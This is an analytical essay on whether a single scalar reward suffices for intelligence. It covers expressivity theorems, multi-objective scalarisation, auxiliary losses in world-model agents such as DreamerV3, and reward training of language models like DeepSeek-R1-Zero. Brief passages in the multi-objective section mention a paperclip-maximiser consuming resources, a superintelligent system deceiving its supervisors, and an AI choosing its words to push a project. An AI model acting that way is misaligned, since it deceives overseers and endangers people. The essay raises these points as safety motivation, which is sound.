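Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe rewards as a language for writing down preferences. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, and two different reward functions can express the same goal. Abel and Ho list several other languages for goals, including ones with constraints and strict priorities, that can express more than Markov reward can. Some of these are harder to compute with, and ease of computation is a large part of the appeal of Markov reward.

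Whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on whether every goal has to satisfy the axioms. Transitivity is hard to reject, since someone with circular preferences has no best option. Completeness is easier to doubt, because a person might have no view about how much mercy is worth a given amount of justice. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the reward hypothesis as a dogma partly because anyone who accepts it can only pursue goals whose parts are always comparable. The paper also mentions the Allais paradox, a well-known set of choices between gambles in which many people violate independence. In response to such evidence, Bowling and colleagues argue that people's behaviour may be irrational even when their goals are not. This is a fair reply when people violate an axiom by mistake, but it doesn't address someone who thinks carefully about an axiom and still rejects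 it.

### When several objectives become a weighted sum

Most practical tasks involve several objectives. A taxi company, for example, wants its cars to be safe, fast and cheap to run. Scalarisation combines several reward signals into one number, usually through a weighted sum, such as two points for each minute saved minus one point for each unit of energy used.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that no other method reproduces the full ranking of policies. Suppose there are reward signals R₁ to Rₖ, and some rule that ranks policies by their expected returns on each signal. If any single Markov reward ranks all the policies in the same order as the rule, then so does a weighted sum

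R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

The theorem resembles one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. He showed that if a group is indifferent between any two lotteries that give every member the same expected utility, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

The theorem excludes the max-min rule, which ranks policies by their lowest expected return. Suppose the can-collecting robot serves two floors, and the manager wants both to benefit. The robot can spend the day on either floor, toss a coin each morning to choose one, or divide the day between them and lose most of it waiting for the lift.

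| Plan | Average cans, floor one | Average cans, floor two | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor one all day | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor two all day | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Divided day | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Max-min ranks the coin toss first. But under any single reward, the expected return from the coin toss is halfway between the returns from the two floors, so it cannot be higher than both. Letting the reward depend on the whole history doesn't help, because the expected return from the coin toss is still an average of the two floors' returns. The manager's ranking violates independence, one of the original four axioms. The two floors are equally good, so by independence a half chance of each should be no better than floor two for certain.

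The outcome changes if the manager wants each day to be fair, rather than the average over many days. The coin toss leaves one floor with nothing every day, while dividing the day gives each floor one can. The manager can express this goal by rewarding the robot each evening with the lower of the day's two totals. A weighted sum of the totals can't express it with any positive weights, because a divided day scores w₁ + w₂ and spending the whole day on the higher-scoring floor always scores at least twice that.

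In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a post on an AI alignment forum, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley draw the same distinction between being fair on average and being fair each time. They point out that an agent whose designer has already combined the objectives into one number can pursue fairness each time but not fairness on average. They also describe two drawbacks of pursuing fairness each time. The robot learns slowly because it gets no reward until the evening. And if chance affects how many cans it finds, its state must include the running totals, because the best next action depends on which floor is behind.

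Constraints cause a similar problem. Suppose a taxi company wants to save as much time as possible while keeping the average trip within an energy budget. Plan X saves one minute and exactly meets the budget. Plan Y saves five minutes but goes one unit over, so the company prefers X. Plan Z saves nothing and uses one unit less than the budget. An equal mix of Y and Z meets the budget on average and saves 2.5 minutes, while an equal mix of X and Z saves only half a minute. The company now prefers the mix with Y, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues conclude from an example like this that constrained objectives do not always fit their account of goals.

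One can question whether the independence axiom should apply to an agent's own random choices. Many reinforcement learning algorithms add a bonus for acting unpredictably, so an agent may value a random choice between two actions above either action. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the axiom only to chance in the environment, not to randomness in the policy. With that restriction, such a bonus follows from the axioms instead of violating them. What counts as a lottery therefore affects which goals appear irrational.

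Skalse and Abate's theorem is strong partly because they require a reward to rank every policy correctly, including all the bad ones. If the reward only had to rank the right policy first, the problem would be nearly trivial. They show that a Markov reward can make any single policy optimal if that policy always takes the same action in the same state. For example, a designer could give the agent one point whenever it does what that policy would do.

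The argument for the stricter standard is that agents in complicated environments rarely find the best policy. A robot will probably end up with a fairly good one, and a reward that ranks the fairly good ones wrongly may lead it to a policy its designers dislike. This is a good reason for anyone who wants to control exactly what an agent does, but it matters less to someone who only wants the agent to become capable.

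### Risk and safety

Someone might prefer a sure 5 points to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5 points. Economists usually explain this caution by saying that each extra point is worth less than the one before. If the value of a total is its square root, for instance, the sure 5 has a value of about 2.24 and the gamble has an average value of only about 1.66.

Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward cannot make this correction in general. They assume a discount factor of at least 0.5, which nearly all applications satisfy. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, one return must equal the other times a positive constant, plus a constant. A Markov reward therefore can't reproduce the square root of the original return, because the square root makes a point worth less to an agent that already has a hundred than to one that has none,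 and a Markov reward doesn't depend on how many points the agent has.

If there is only one gamble, the designer can solve the problem by giving 2.24 points for the safe option and 3.32 for winning the gamble, so that an ordinary reward maximiser chooses the safe option. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this can work when there is only one way to reach each state, but the designer then needs detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward may produce different behaviour in other environments. The designer can also solve the problem by including a running total in the state. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires and colleagues, 2025) develops a method of this kind, in which the agent carries a "stock". According to Abel and Ho, the method allows goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

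Silver and his co-authors wrote in 2021 that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. The theorems support the claim about weighted combinations, but the claim about attitudes to risk holds only if the reward or the state includes enough of the history, as a state does when there is only one way to reach it.

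Some instructions concern what an agent could do rather than what it does. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks, and give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". For any particular building, a designer can penalize every state from which the robot could not get back. But no single reward will express the instruction in every building, because the same staircase may be a dead end in one and not in another. The designer would have to know the layout of each building in advance, which the robot was supposed to learn.

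*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) examines what happens without the continuity axiom. Melvin Hausner had shown in the 1950s that preferences satisfying the other three axioms can be represented by giving each option a list of numbers in order of priority. The option with the higher first number is preferred, and the second number matters only if the first numbers are equal. The paper adds an axiom called Safety First, under which some outcome is so bad that even the smallest chance of it makes a plan worse than any safe plan. Continuity then fails, because no mixture of the disaster and a good outcome is exactly as good as a mediocre safe one. The agent needs a two-part reward, with one part for the probability of avoiding the disaster and the other for everything else.

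Such an agent is still fairly easy to reason about. It always has a best policy that depends only on the current state and involves no randomness, and the same policy is best wherever the agent starts. Agents with constraints may have no such policy. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals with absolute priorities may be uncommon in practice, and that a simpler scalar reward may be enough if the environment is known and fixed.

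Probably few people have goals like this. A taxi that followed Safety First literally would take any detour, however long, to reduce the chance of a fatal crash by one in a trillion. People accept small risks every time they travel, even if they say safety comes first. In a simple environment, a large penalty also has the same effect as an absolute priority. If policies with different crash risks always differ by at least one percentage point, and their other rewards never differ by more than 10 in total, any crash penalty above 1,000 makes the safer policy score higher.

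### The case for several rewards

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Peter Vamplew and eleven co-authors reply to "Reward is Enough". They accept that intelligence may come from maximising reward, but argue that the reward should be a vector, with a separate number for each objective. Part of their case comes from biology. Evolution selects only for reproductive success, but the animals it produces pursue many things, such as food, water, company and sex. An animal must respond to pain immediately but can leave hunger for hours or days. Animals even have several detectors for salt, in the mouth, the gut and the blood.

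Supporters of scalar reward might look for one signal in the brain that combines all of these. Dopamine, the obvious candidate, looks more like a signal of surprise than a measure of reward, because animals release it when a reward is better than expected. Part of the front of the brain may measure the value of different rewards on a common scale. If so, their relative values change, since food has a higher value there when the animal is hungry.

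This is good evidence that animals have several internal signals, but weaker evidence that no single reward could describe what they want. A single reward can account for a changing exchange rate if the state includes hunger. The reward for a meal could be 10 for a starving animal and 1 for one that has just eaten, and it would still be a Markov reward. The animal also has to choose between eating and drinking, so it must be able to compare them. The evidence would be stronger if animals' choices violated the axioms in a way that no description of their internal state could explain.

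Vamplew and his co-authors also argue that agents with vector reward adapt better when priorities change. If the can-collecting robot has learned that its plans yield (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1), and the manager decides that cans from floor two count double, it can recalculate at once and go to floor two. A robot that has only ever received the total number of cans knows only the totals 4, 4 and 2, so it can't tell which floor the cans came from. It has to learn the new values by experience, although Vamplew and his colleagues grant that it might keep a model of how the building works. This advantage covers only objectives that the designer thought to include, so neither robot would have learned where the umbrellas were.

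An agent with a single external reward might also develop several internal ones. Evolution did something similar, as Vamplew and his co-authors acknowledge in *Scalar reward is not enough*. An agent that learned to treat the taste of a nutrient as a reward, for instance, would get feedback long before it felt any benefit to its health. They argue that an artificial agent would have to change its own internal structure to do this, and that designing the objectives directly is more practical. Direct design may be more practical, but "Reward is Enough" is about what a single reward can bring about. If one reward can lead an agent to form many internal objectives, then an agent with many objectives is not evidence against that hypothesis.

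Their last argument is about safety. They were struck by the pebble collector's resemblance to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They think separate rewards for safety, legality and ethics would make such an outcome less likely and an agent easier to supervise. The agent could explain that it turned left because doing so halved the chance of hitting somebody, although it took a few seconds longer. If a parrot got loose in an automated factory, a system with separate objectives could detect that it had never weighed an animal's safety against production, and could stop and ask what to do. After an accident, the people responsible could adjust the trade-off and choose another policy without starting again.

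These are good reasons to design agents this way, although the authors concede that a superintelligent system might deceive its supervisors whatever form its reward took. A vector reward also protects only the objectives that someone has included in it. None of this is evidence against the hypothesis. If an agent rewarded only for collecting pebbles became intelligent enough to endanger humanity, Silver and his co-authors would have been right that a single reward can produce intelligence.

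Silver and his co-authors regard multi-objective learning as a special case of maximising cumulative reward, and expect a solution to the general problem to cover it. Vamplew and his co-authors reply that a single reward is a vector of length one, so vector rewards are the general case. They report that Sutton told them after a talk in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

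Both sides have a point. An agent with vector reward still has to decide what to do, and Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that it uses a utility function to turn the vector into a single number. The difference, they say, is that this happens inside the agent. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly observes that the main methods for handling several rewards optimise a scalar built from them. In practice, the question is usually when to combine the objectives, and combining them early loses information.

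One reader of the forum post didn't see why splitting the reward into several channels was particularly interesting, since people have a lot of information about human values and would want to put it into an AI in other ways too. The reply was that the authors were not recommending reinforcement learning as the best route to general AI, but that DeepMind had the resources to try it and should use several objectives if it did. Another reader thought "Reward is Enough" was reductionist almost to the point of self-parody, and suggested that all its supporting arguments would work equally well for the hypothesis that "physics is enough". The comparison is unfair in one respect, because physics applies just as well to unintelligent agents, whereas the reward hypothesis is supposed to explain why successful agents have certain abilities. The same reader complained more reasonably that people who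 think reward explains everything should be more interested in what real reward signals look like.

When developers train language models on human judgements, they usually reduce people's comparisons to one score. *LEMUR* (2026) warns that this can mix up distinct criteria, and describes a method that learns a separate reward for each criterion from feedback. In *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Park and Sung (2025) say that most multi-objective methods handle between two and four objectives. They tested theirs on problems with up to sixteen.

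*EvoIdeator* (2026) shows how easily a single number can misrepresent a goal. It trains a language model to propose scientific ideas and scores each idea against five primary criteria, such as feasibility, and several secondary ones. The primary criteria are supposed to have strict priority. If an idea meets at least four of them, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of criteria it meets, so that the model can make progress early in training. With one point per criterion, an idea that meets every criterion earns 5, while one that fails two primary criteria but meets three secondary ones earns 6, so the formula can reward a worse idea more highly.

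### Does the hypothesis need every goal?

The reward-is-enough hypothesis requires only some reward that an agent can't maximize without the abilities in question. Silver and his co-authors could therefore accept every theorem about goals that a reward can't express, because a reward can express the goal of collecting pebbles.

The theorems are a stronger objection to the broader argument that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI, because a perfect reward maximiser might be unable to pursue the goals that a single reward cannot express, however intelligent it was. They also matter for attempts to describe human values as a single reward, since people may care about fairness on average or refuse to compare some things.

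To challenge the hypothesis itself, a critic would need to identify an ability that agents can acquire only by pursuing a goal that no scalar reward can express. Vamplew and his co-authors come closest in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They accept that a scalar reward is sufficient for knowledge, learning, imitation and basic language, but doubt that it can account for the most sophisticated human uses of language, such as persuading someone to do something without losing their trust. However, an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles has a reason to keep a helper's trust if it will need that person again, because their help gets it more pebbles. A single long-term return can make an agent balance many things, provided that they all affect the return. Their claim that a scalar agent would struggle to generalise to new tasks is harder to answer, but it concerns how the agent would cope with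 a different reward, not how well it pursues its own.

Memory shows more clearly how the form of the reward affects which abilities an agent needs. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between a further 0 and 1. If its goal gives enough weight to a predictable total, it should always choose the opposite of what it received, so it has to remember the first result. With an ordinary Markov reward, it would always choose 1. When an agent can observe the full state of its environment, a Markov reward never requires memory, because some best policy depends only on the current state. A goal that depends on history can require memory even then. The squirrel needs memory despite its simple reward because it can't see the nuts it has buried.

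Abel and colleagues suggest extending their analysis to the reward-is-enough hypothesis by asking whether a reward can produce the right kinds of cognition as well as the right behaviour. These theorems solve different problems. They establish whether a suitable reward exists and which policies it would favour, but not whether an agent could learn such a policy from that reward alone.

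## Is reward a rich enough signal to learn from?

A reward can express a goal perfectly and still give an agent very little information about how to achieve it. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, so its result carries at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If one outcome is much more likely, the result carries less. A player who wins 99% of games gets about 0.08 bits per result on average, and a robot trying codes on a six-digit lock gets almost nothing from each failure.

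Observations carry far more data than rewards do. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) puts AlphaZero's training at 21 million games (the figure for Go). A professional who played five games a day would need 11,500 years to play that many. The results of all those games amount to at most 21 million bits. A colour image of 84 by 84 pixels takes about 169,000 bits to store, so 124 such images take up as much space as the 21 million results. An agent that receives 15 images per second receives 124 in about eight seconds.

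The comparison exaggerates the difference. Most pixels resemble their neighbours, most images resemble the one before, and much of the remaining information is irrelevant to the task. AlphaZero also learned from more than the results of its games, because its search used the rules to produce a training target for every move. But an agent without a perfect model of its world can't rely on such a search, so the shortage of information is a serious problem for it.

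### Learning from more than the reward

*Reward is Enough* (Silver et al.) raises the objection that reward may not be a rich enough signal to learn from, and replies that an effective agent may use other signals from its experience to help it earn future reward. It can learn a value function, predict its observations or watch what other agents do.

A value function lets an agent learn before the reward arrives. Suppose the can-collecting robot has found the five cans in the canteen once and has raised its estimate for the passage from 0 to 2.5. The next time it enters the passage, it can raise its estimate for the right-hand door without waiting to reach the canteen. The estimates serve as secondary signals that can spread backwards through a long chain of states. However, all of this information originally comes from the cans, so every estimate stays at zero until the robot finds some.

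Predicting observations gives an agent information that the reward doesn't contain. A robot that tries to predict its next camera image finds out at every step how wrong it was, even if it never finds a can. Researchers call such an extra training target an auxiliary loss, where a loss is a measure of error that training tries to reduce.

DeepMind had tested auxiliary losses five years before the hypothesis appeared, in work that Silver co-authored. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, started with an agent that learned only from reward and added three tasks. The agent had to predict whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero, practise estimating values on stored experience, and learn how to change the pixels in each of 400 small squares of its view as much as possible. It never used these pixel-changing policies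 to act, and learned them only to improve the part of the network that all the tasks shared.

The new agent, UNREAL, raised the average score on 13 levels of a three-dimensional game called Labyrinth from 54% to 87% of an expert human's. It reached the old agent's best performance about ten times faster. When Jaderberg and colleagues instead had the old agent reconstruct its input image on some maze levels, it learned faster at first but ended up with lower scores than it got with no extra task. They suspected that reconstruction made the network focus on irrelevant parts of the image. An auxiliary loss can therefore supply a lot of information and still lower the agent's final score.

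Ye and colleagues built their agent, EfficientZero, on MuZero, a program that learns a model of its environment from reward, value and policy targets alone. They argued that none of these targets gives enough signal to learn the model when experience is limited. They therefore added a consistency loss, which trains the model to predict the agent's next internal state, a list of at least a few hundred numbers, as computed from the next real image. With two hours of play per game, EfficientZero's mean score on a set of Atari games was 194.3% of human performance, and its median was 109%. Two other changes contributed to the score, but Ye and colleagues describe the consistency loss as critical in most environments with complex observations and little data.

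MuZero had achieved superhuman results on Atari without this loss, but it used far more experience. So targets derived from reward can be enough to learn these games, but learning from them alone is slow.

### What DreamerV3 learns from

The most informative experiment of this kind comes from Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. Their agent, DreamerV3, learns a world model and then practises inside it:

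1. An encoder compresses each image into a code.
2. A sequence model keeps a memory of earlier codes and actions, and uses it to predict the next code.
3. From the code and the memory, the model predicts the reward and whether the episode will continue. It also reconstructs the image.
4. The model imagines short sequences of future states. On these, a critic learns to estimate returns and an actor learns to choose actions.

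Training reduces several losses together. The main one is

−log p(image) − log p(reward) − log p(continue)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Two further terms make the codes and the predictions of them agree. The actor and critic work only from the code and the memory and never receive the image itself, so if the model drops a detail, they cannot use it.

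In the video game Minecraft, DreamerV3 had to find a diamond, and it got one point for each of twelve items on the way. Apart from tiny rewards for health, the agent receives at most twelve points in an episode of up to 36,000 steps. A record of when each point arrived would take fewer than 200 bits, while the images from a full episode, at 64 by 64 pixels, take about 3.5 billion bits.

Hafner and colleagues trained two altered versions of the agent on 14 tasks to find out which signals mattered. Neural networks learn from gradients, which are calculations of how to change each parameter to reduce a loss. In the first version, the researchers stopped the reward and value gradients from changing the model's internal representations. The agent could still learn to predict rewards and values from those representations, but their contents depended on reconstruction. In the second version, the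 researchers stopped the reconstruction gradients instead, so the contents depended on reward and value.

Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, an earlier version of the paper, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) add that reward and value gradients further improved performance on some tasks. By contrast, they write, most earlier algorithms relied mainly on reward and value.

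In both versions, the actor still learned from reward to maximise return, and its choices still determined which images the model received. The experiment tested what shapes the agent's internal picture of its world, which for DreamerV3 is mainly the images. If a DreamerV3 agent controlled the can-collecting robot, learning to reconstruct images would lead it to store information about the noticeboard in the passage, even though the notices never helped it find a can.

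The result also applies to only one design, which was built around reconstruction. An agent designed to learn from reward alone might cope better without reconstruction. Hafner and colleagues ran several such agents on Minecraft, and none found a diamond in 100 million steps, while every DreamerV3 run found at least one. But those agents differed from DreamerV3 in many ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with gradients. Even DreamerV3 obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes at the end of training.

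Its successor, Dreamer 4, relies even less on reward to learn about the world. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, its world model learns mostly from varied, unlabeled videos and needs only a small amount of data that includes actions. The agent then learns its tasks by reinforcement learning inside this model.

### Agents that drop reconstruction

Reconstructing every pixel is wasteful if most of them don't matter, and several groups have removed reconstruction from Dreamer. In *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026), a network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and the agent's memory instead has to predict the features of the next image.

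This method would fail if the network gave every image the same list, because the predictions would be perfect but the lists would be useless. Hauri and Zenke avoid this by keeping the prediction loss from changing the target lists and by making the predictor learn faster than the rest of the model.

They tested the agent on Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft, with one million steps of experience. The Crafter score gives extra weight to rare achievements, so an agent gains more by unlocking a new achievement in 1% of episodes than by raising its success rate on another from 90% to 100%.

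| Agent | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2% |
| Dreamer-CDP without gradients from reward prediction | 12.7% |
| Dreamer-CDP without feature prediction | 3.2% |
| DreamerV3, with reconstruction | 14.5% |
| MuDreamer, which predicts actions and values instead | 7.3% |
| DreamerPro, which groups similar images instead | 4.7% |

The 3.2% agent is DreamerV3 without its reconstruction loss. It still predicted rewards and its own next code, but that was not nearly enough for it to perform well. Removing feature prediction lowered performance by 13 points, while preventing reward prediction from shaping the model lowered it by 3.5. This agrees with the result from Hafner and colleagues and quantifies it, although only for one game.

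The difference between Dreamer-CDP and DreamerV3 could easily be due to chance. Hauri and Zenke also report the total reward each agent collected, which is arguably the more relevant measure for a hypothesis about maximising reward. DreamerV3 collected more, 11.7 against 9.8.

Two other agents from 2026 take a similar approach. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) describes one that also predicts the features of the next image. It did better on tasks that require memory and navigation in a set of three-dimensional rooms, and matched strong competitors at controlling simulated bodies. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) changes DreamerV3 only by replacing reconstruction with a loss that aligns the agent's internal state with the features of the current image and discourages those features from duplicating one another.

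None of these agents uses reconstruction, but they all use an auxiliary loss. Their success shows that an agent need not model every pixel, but not that reward alone would have been sufficient.

### Byrnes's argument for separate training signals

In the essay *Reward Is Not Enough* (which shares its title with Glukhov's later paper), Byrnes (2021) argues that brains and capable artificial agents need parts that learn from different signals. His first example is a young songbird. To learn its song, the bird should get more reward the better it sounds. But it also has to decide whether to practise or look for food, and the worse it sings, the more it needs to practise. If good singing is the only reward, a bad singer will find practice unrewarding and give up. Rewarding improvement instead doesn't solve the problem, because a bird that improves slowly would still get little reward from practising.

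According to Byrnes, evolution's solution was to send different signals to different parts of the brain. The part that controls the song gets more reward when the song sounds better, and the part that decides how to spend time gets more reward for practising when the song sounds worse.

If the bird's only reward were attracting a mate next spring, that reward would still favour the right behaviour, because the best policy would include plenty of practice now. But the bird would get only one result a year and would have to work out which of its thousands of notes had helped. Byrnes argues that an animal can't feasibly learn from some rewards within its lifetime, even if they describe the right goal.

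His other main example is about perception in a brain where every bad event adjusts every connection to make that event less likely. Ned goes camping in the outback, wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. Afterwards he is less keen on camping, which is what the designer wanted. But he is also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system is less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider.

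A better-chosen reward would help in the long run. If Ned were punished by spider bites instead of by the sight of spiders, he would not benefit from failing to see them. But an agent would still need parts trained for accuracy. Even the simplest version of the can-collecting robot has such parts, which adjust its estimate for each door towards the number of cans it found there. If the robot adjusted its estimates to be as high as possible, both would soon reach a million cans, and it would have no basis for choosing between the doors. Similarly, in DreamerV3 only the actor learns to maximise return, while the critic and the world model learn to predict correctly.

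Byrnes thinks the brain follows the same principle on a larger scale. In his reading of the neuroscience, early sensory processing learns by prediction, several regions have their own training signals, and the brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate rewards, hardly learn at all. He also suggests that an AI system designing a solar panel should have a separate reward for honest communication, so that it doesn't choose its words to advance the project. This proposal is about safety, so it would be worth considering even if one reward were enough for intelligence.

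### Rewards inside rewards

Byrnes then considers two things that "Reward is enough" might mean. One is that evolution produced intelligent animals by maximising reproductive success, which he regards as trivially true. The other is that each animal learns during its lifetime from a single reward, which he regards as mostly false.

The evolutionary claim is less trivial than he suggests. The existence of humans proves that selection for reproductive success can produce intelligence, but the same selection also produced plants. It doesn't follow that most rewards in most rich environments would produce intelligence, which the hypothesis requires.

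Silver and his co-authors do separate the two processes, although only in a footnote and a few lines about evolution. They note that an agent's internal reward may differ from the goal of its design, as long as it serves that goal. The idea comes from *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a 2010 paper by Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg. In outline, they distinguish a fitness function F, which measures how well a whole lifetime went, from the reward r that the agent learns from. The best reward is the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

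r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h), where h is the lifetime of an agent that learns from r

The best reward for training an agent need not be the designer's own objective. Suppose a can-collecting robot must turn left or right at each of ten junctions to reach any cans, and a wrong turn ends the run. If it is rewarded only for cans and chooses at random, it needs 1,024 runs on average to find the first one. Now suppose it also gets a tenth of a point for each junction it passes, and remembers which turns worked and which didn't. It can make at most one mistake per junction, so it will reach the cans within eleven runs. The junction reward helps the robot collect more cans, even though the designer cares only about cans.

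For the squirrel, F is reproductive success and r includes hunger. A squirrel that learned only from having offspring would get very little feedback in its life, whereas it gets hungry every day.

A separate reward makes learning much faster for the individual, but somebody or something has to find a good r. The robot's designer had to know where the junctions were. Evolution worked without such knowledge, through selection on roughly the number of descendants each animal left, a signal that carries very little information. This was enough because selection acted on an enormous number of animals over hundreds of millions of years. Most AI developers can't run a search on that scale, so they usually choose rewards and auxiliary losses themselves.

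### Is reward still enough if other losses are allowed?

Byrnes anticipates the reply that an agent with several training signals is just a more sophisticated reinforcement learning algorithm. He would accept this, but says he didn't get that impression from the paper or its title. "Reward Is Enough" does, however, answer the objection about thin signals in a very similar way. It says that an agent may pursue reward indirectly, through subgoals such as learning representations and models, and it describes its main hypothesis as agnostic about the nature of the agent. The hypothesis therefore doesn't settle whether an engineer should use reconstruction, and neither DreamerV3 nor Byrnes's songbird refutes it.

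Agents that learn from images do much better when they also learn from something other than reward, at least when experience is limited. Large language models depart even further from learning by reward alone, because they learn from text before they receive any reward. "Reward is enough" would therefore be poor practical advice if it meant that every change to an agent's parameters should come from reward.

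"Enough" is too loose a term if it allows any additional loss that helps the agent get reward. A designer could then add one loss for recognising objects, another for parsing sentences and a third for predicting what people will do, and describe them all as means to reward. The hypothesis was supposed to make such specialised objectives unnecessary.

The most defensible version lies between these. It allows general-purpose losses, such as predicting observations, that need no labels and aren't specific to any one ability, but only if they increase the agent's return. It would keep UNREAL's pixel-changing task but not the image reconstruction that Jaderberg and colleagues tried on a simpler agent. This version does give some guidance on building an agent, since it implies that nobody needs to design a separate objective for each ability. DreamerV3 is good evidence for it. With a single set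 of training settings, the agent performed well on more than 150 tasks, and each new task required only a new environment and its reward.

This version also weakens Sutton's suggestion that specifying the reward is enough to make an agent develop a model. DreamerV3's designers also specified a reconstruction loss, and the agent's learning depended mostly on that loss. Because the loss stays the same when the reward changes, two DreamerV3 agents with different rewards might retain much the same information from the same images, although their different goals would usually lead them to see different images.

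## Does reward training give language models abilities they lacked?

During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from an enormous amount of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers then often train it on verifiable rewards, which are based on automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests. In this second stage, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action and the model is the policy.

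The stage of training that a language model's abilities come from matters for the reward-is-enough hypothesis. If the finished model can do things the base model can't, reward training has added abilities. Otherwise, the model's abilities come from predicting text, and reward only makes it use them.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Developers usually have a model imitate worked solutions before they train it on rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek skipped this step with R1-Zero, one of the models it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). After pretraining, R1-Zero learned from rewards alone.

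For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program rewarded each answer for being correct, and also for keeping the reasoning and the result in separate marked sections. The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compared each answer's reward r with the rest of its group:

A = (r − group average) / (group standard deviation)

GRPO makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If all 16 answers have the right format and 4 are correct, the correct ones get A = 1.73 and the others get A = −0.58. If none is correct, all 16 get A = 0, and the model learns nothing from that question.

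During training, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other methods, although the reward depended only on the answers' format and final result.

R1-Zero's rewards contained little information. Training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. If each verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, the total is at most about the size of 31 uncompressed colour images of 84 by 84 pixels. R1-Zero therefore probably learned most of its mathematics from its earlier training on text, though it could still have learned a good deal from the rewards about when and how to use it.

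R1-Zero's abilities also stayed close to what the reward covered. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer, and it was weak at writing and general questions. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek added thousands of example conversations and further rewards based on human preferences.

### What a base model can do in many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with reward-trained versions of the same models, and let each of them try every problem many times. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on any one attempt, then for that problem

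pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with probability p = 0.01 of solving a problem on any one attempt will almost certainly fail if it tries once, but its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 0.92.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model has a 1% chance of solving each one on any attempt. Its expected score is 1% with one attempt and 92% with 256. If training raises that chance to 50% on one problem and lowers it to 0 on the other, the expected score becomes 25% with one attempt and 50% with 256.

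Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

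With hundreds of attempts, a model may sometimes guess the right number, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of simple word problems, the base model had written at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the reward-trained model to 23 of 25. The check on AIME covered only a handful of problems, but results were similar on programming problems, which are very hard to solve by luck.

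They also tested distillation, in which a small model imitates the solutions of a stronger one. The distilled model did better than its base model no matter how many attempts both were given. In this comparison, imitation, but not reward training, added abilities, which is roughly the opposite of what one would expect from Silver and Sutton. But the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, was itself trained on rewards, so reward may have contributed indirectly.

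Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods. They suggest that training on a larger scale, better exploration or longer interaction with an environment might produce new reasoning.

Pass@k is a good measure of which solutions a model can produce at all, but it understates the value of reliability. If a problem needs ten steps in a row and a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it will solve the problem about once in 170,000 attempts. Nobody would ordinarily say that this model can solve the problem. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will solve it more than a third of the time. Making existing skills more reliable can therefore give a model new abilities on longer tasks.

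### Where reward changes an answer

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* supports Yue and colleagues' conclusion on easier problems. This 2026 paper examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The researchers attribute most of the effect of short training to better formatting, and find that longer training also modestly improves reasoning.

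Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for which choices produce the improvement. They ran a base model and its reward-trained version side by side on the same answer. They let the base model continue wherever both models preferred the same next token, and used the reward-trained model's token at the about 4% of positions where the models disagreed.

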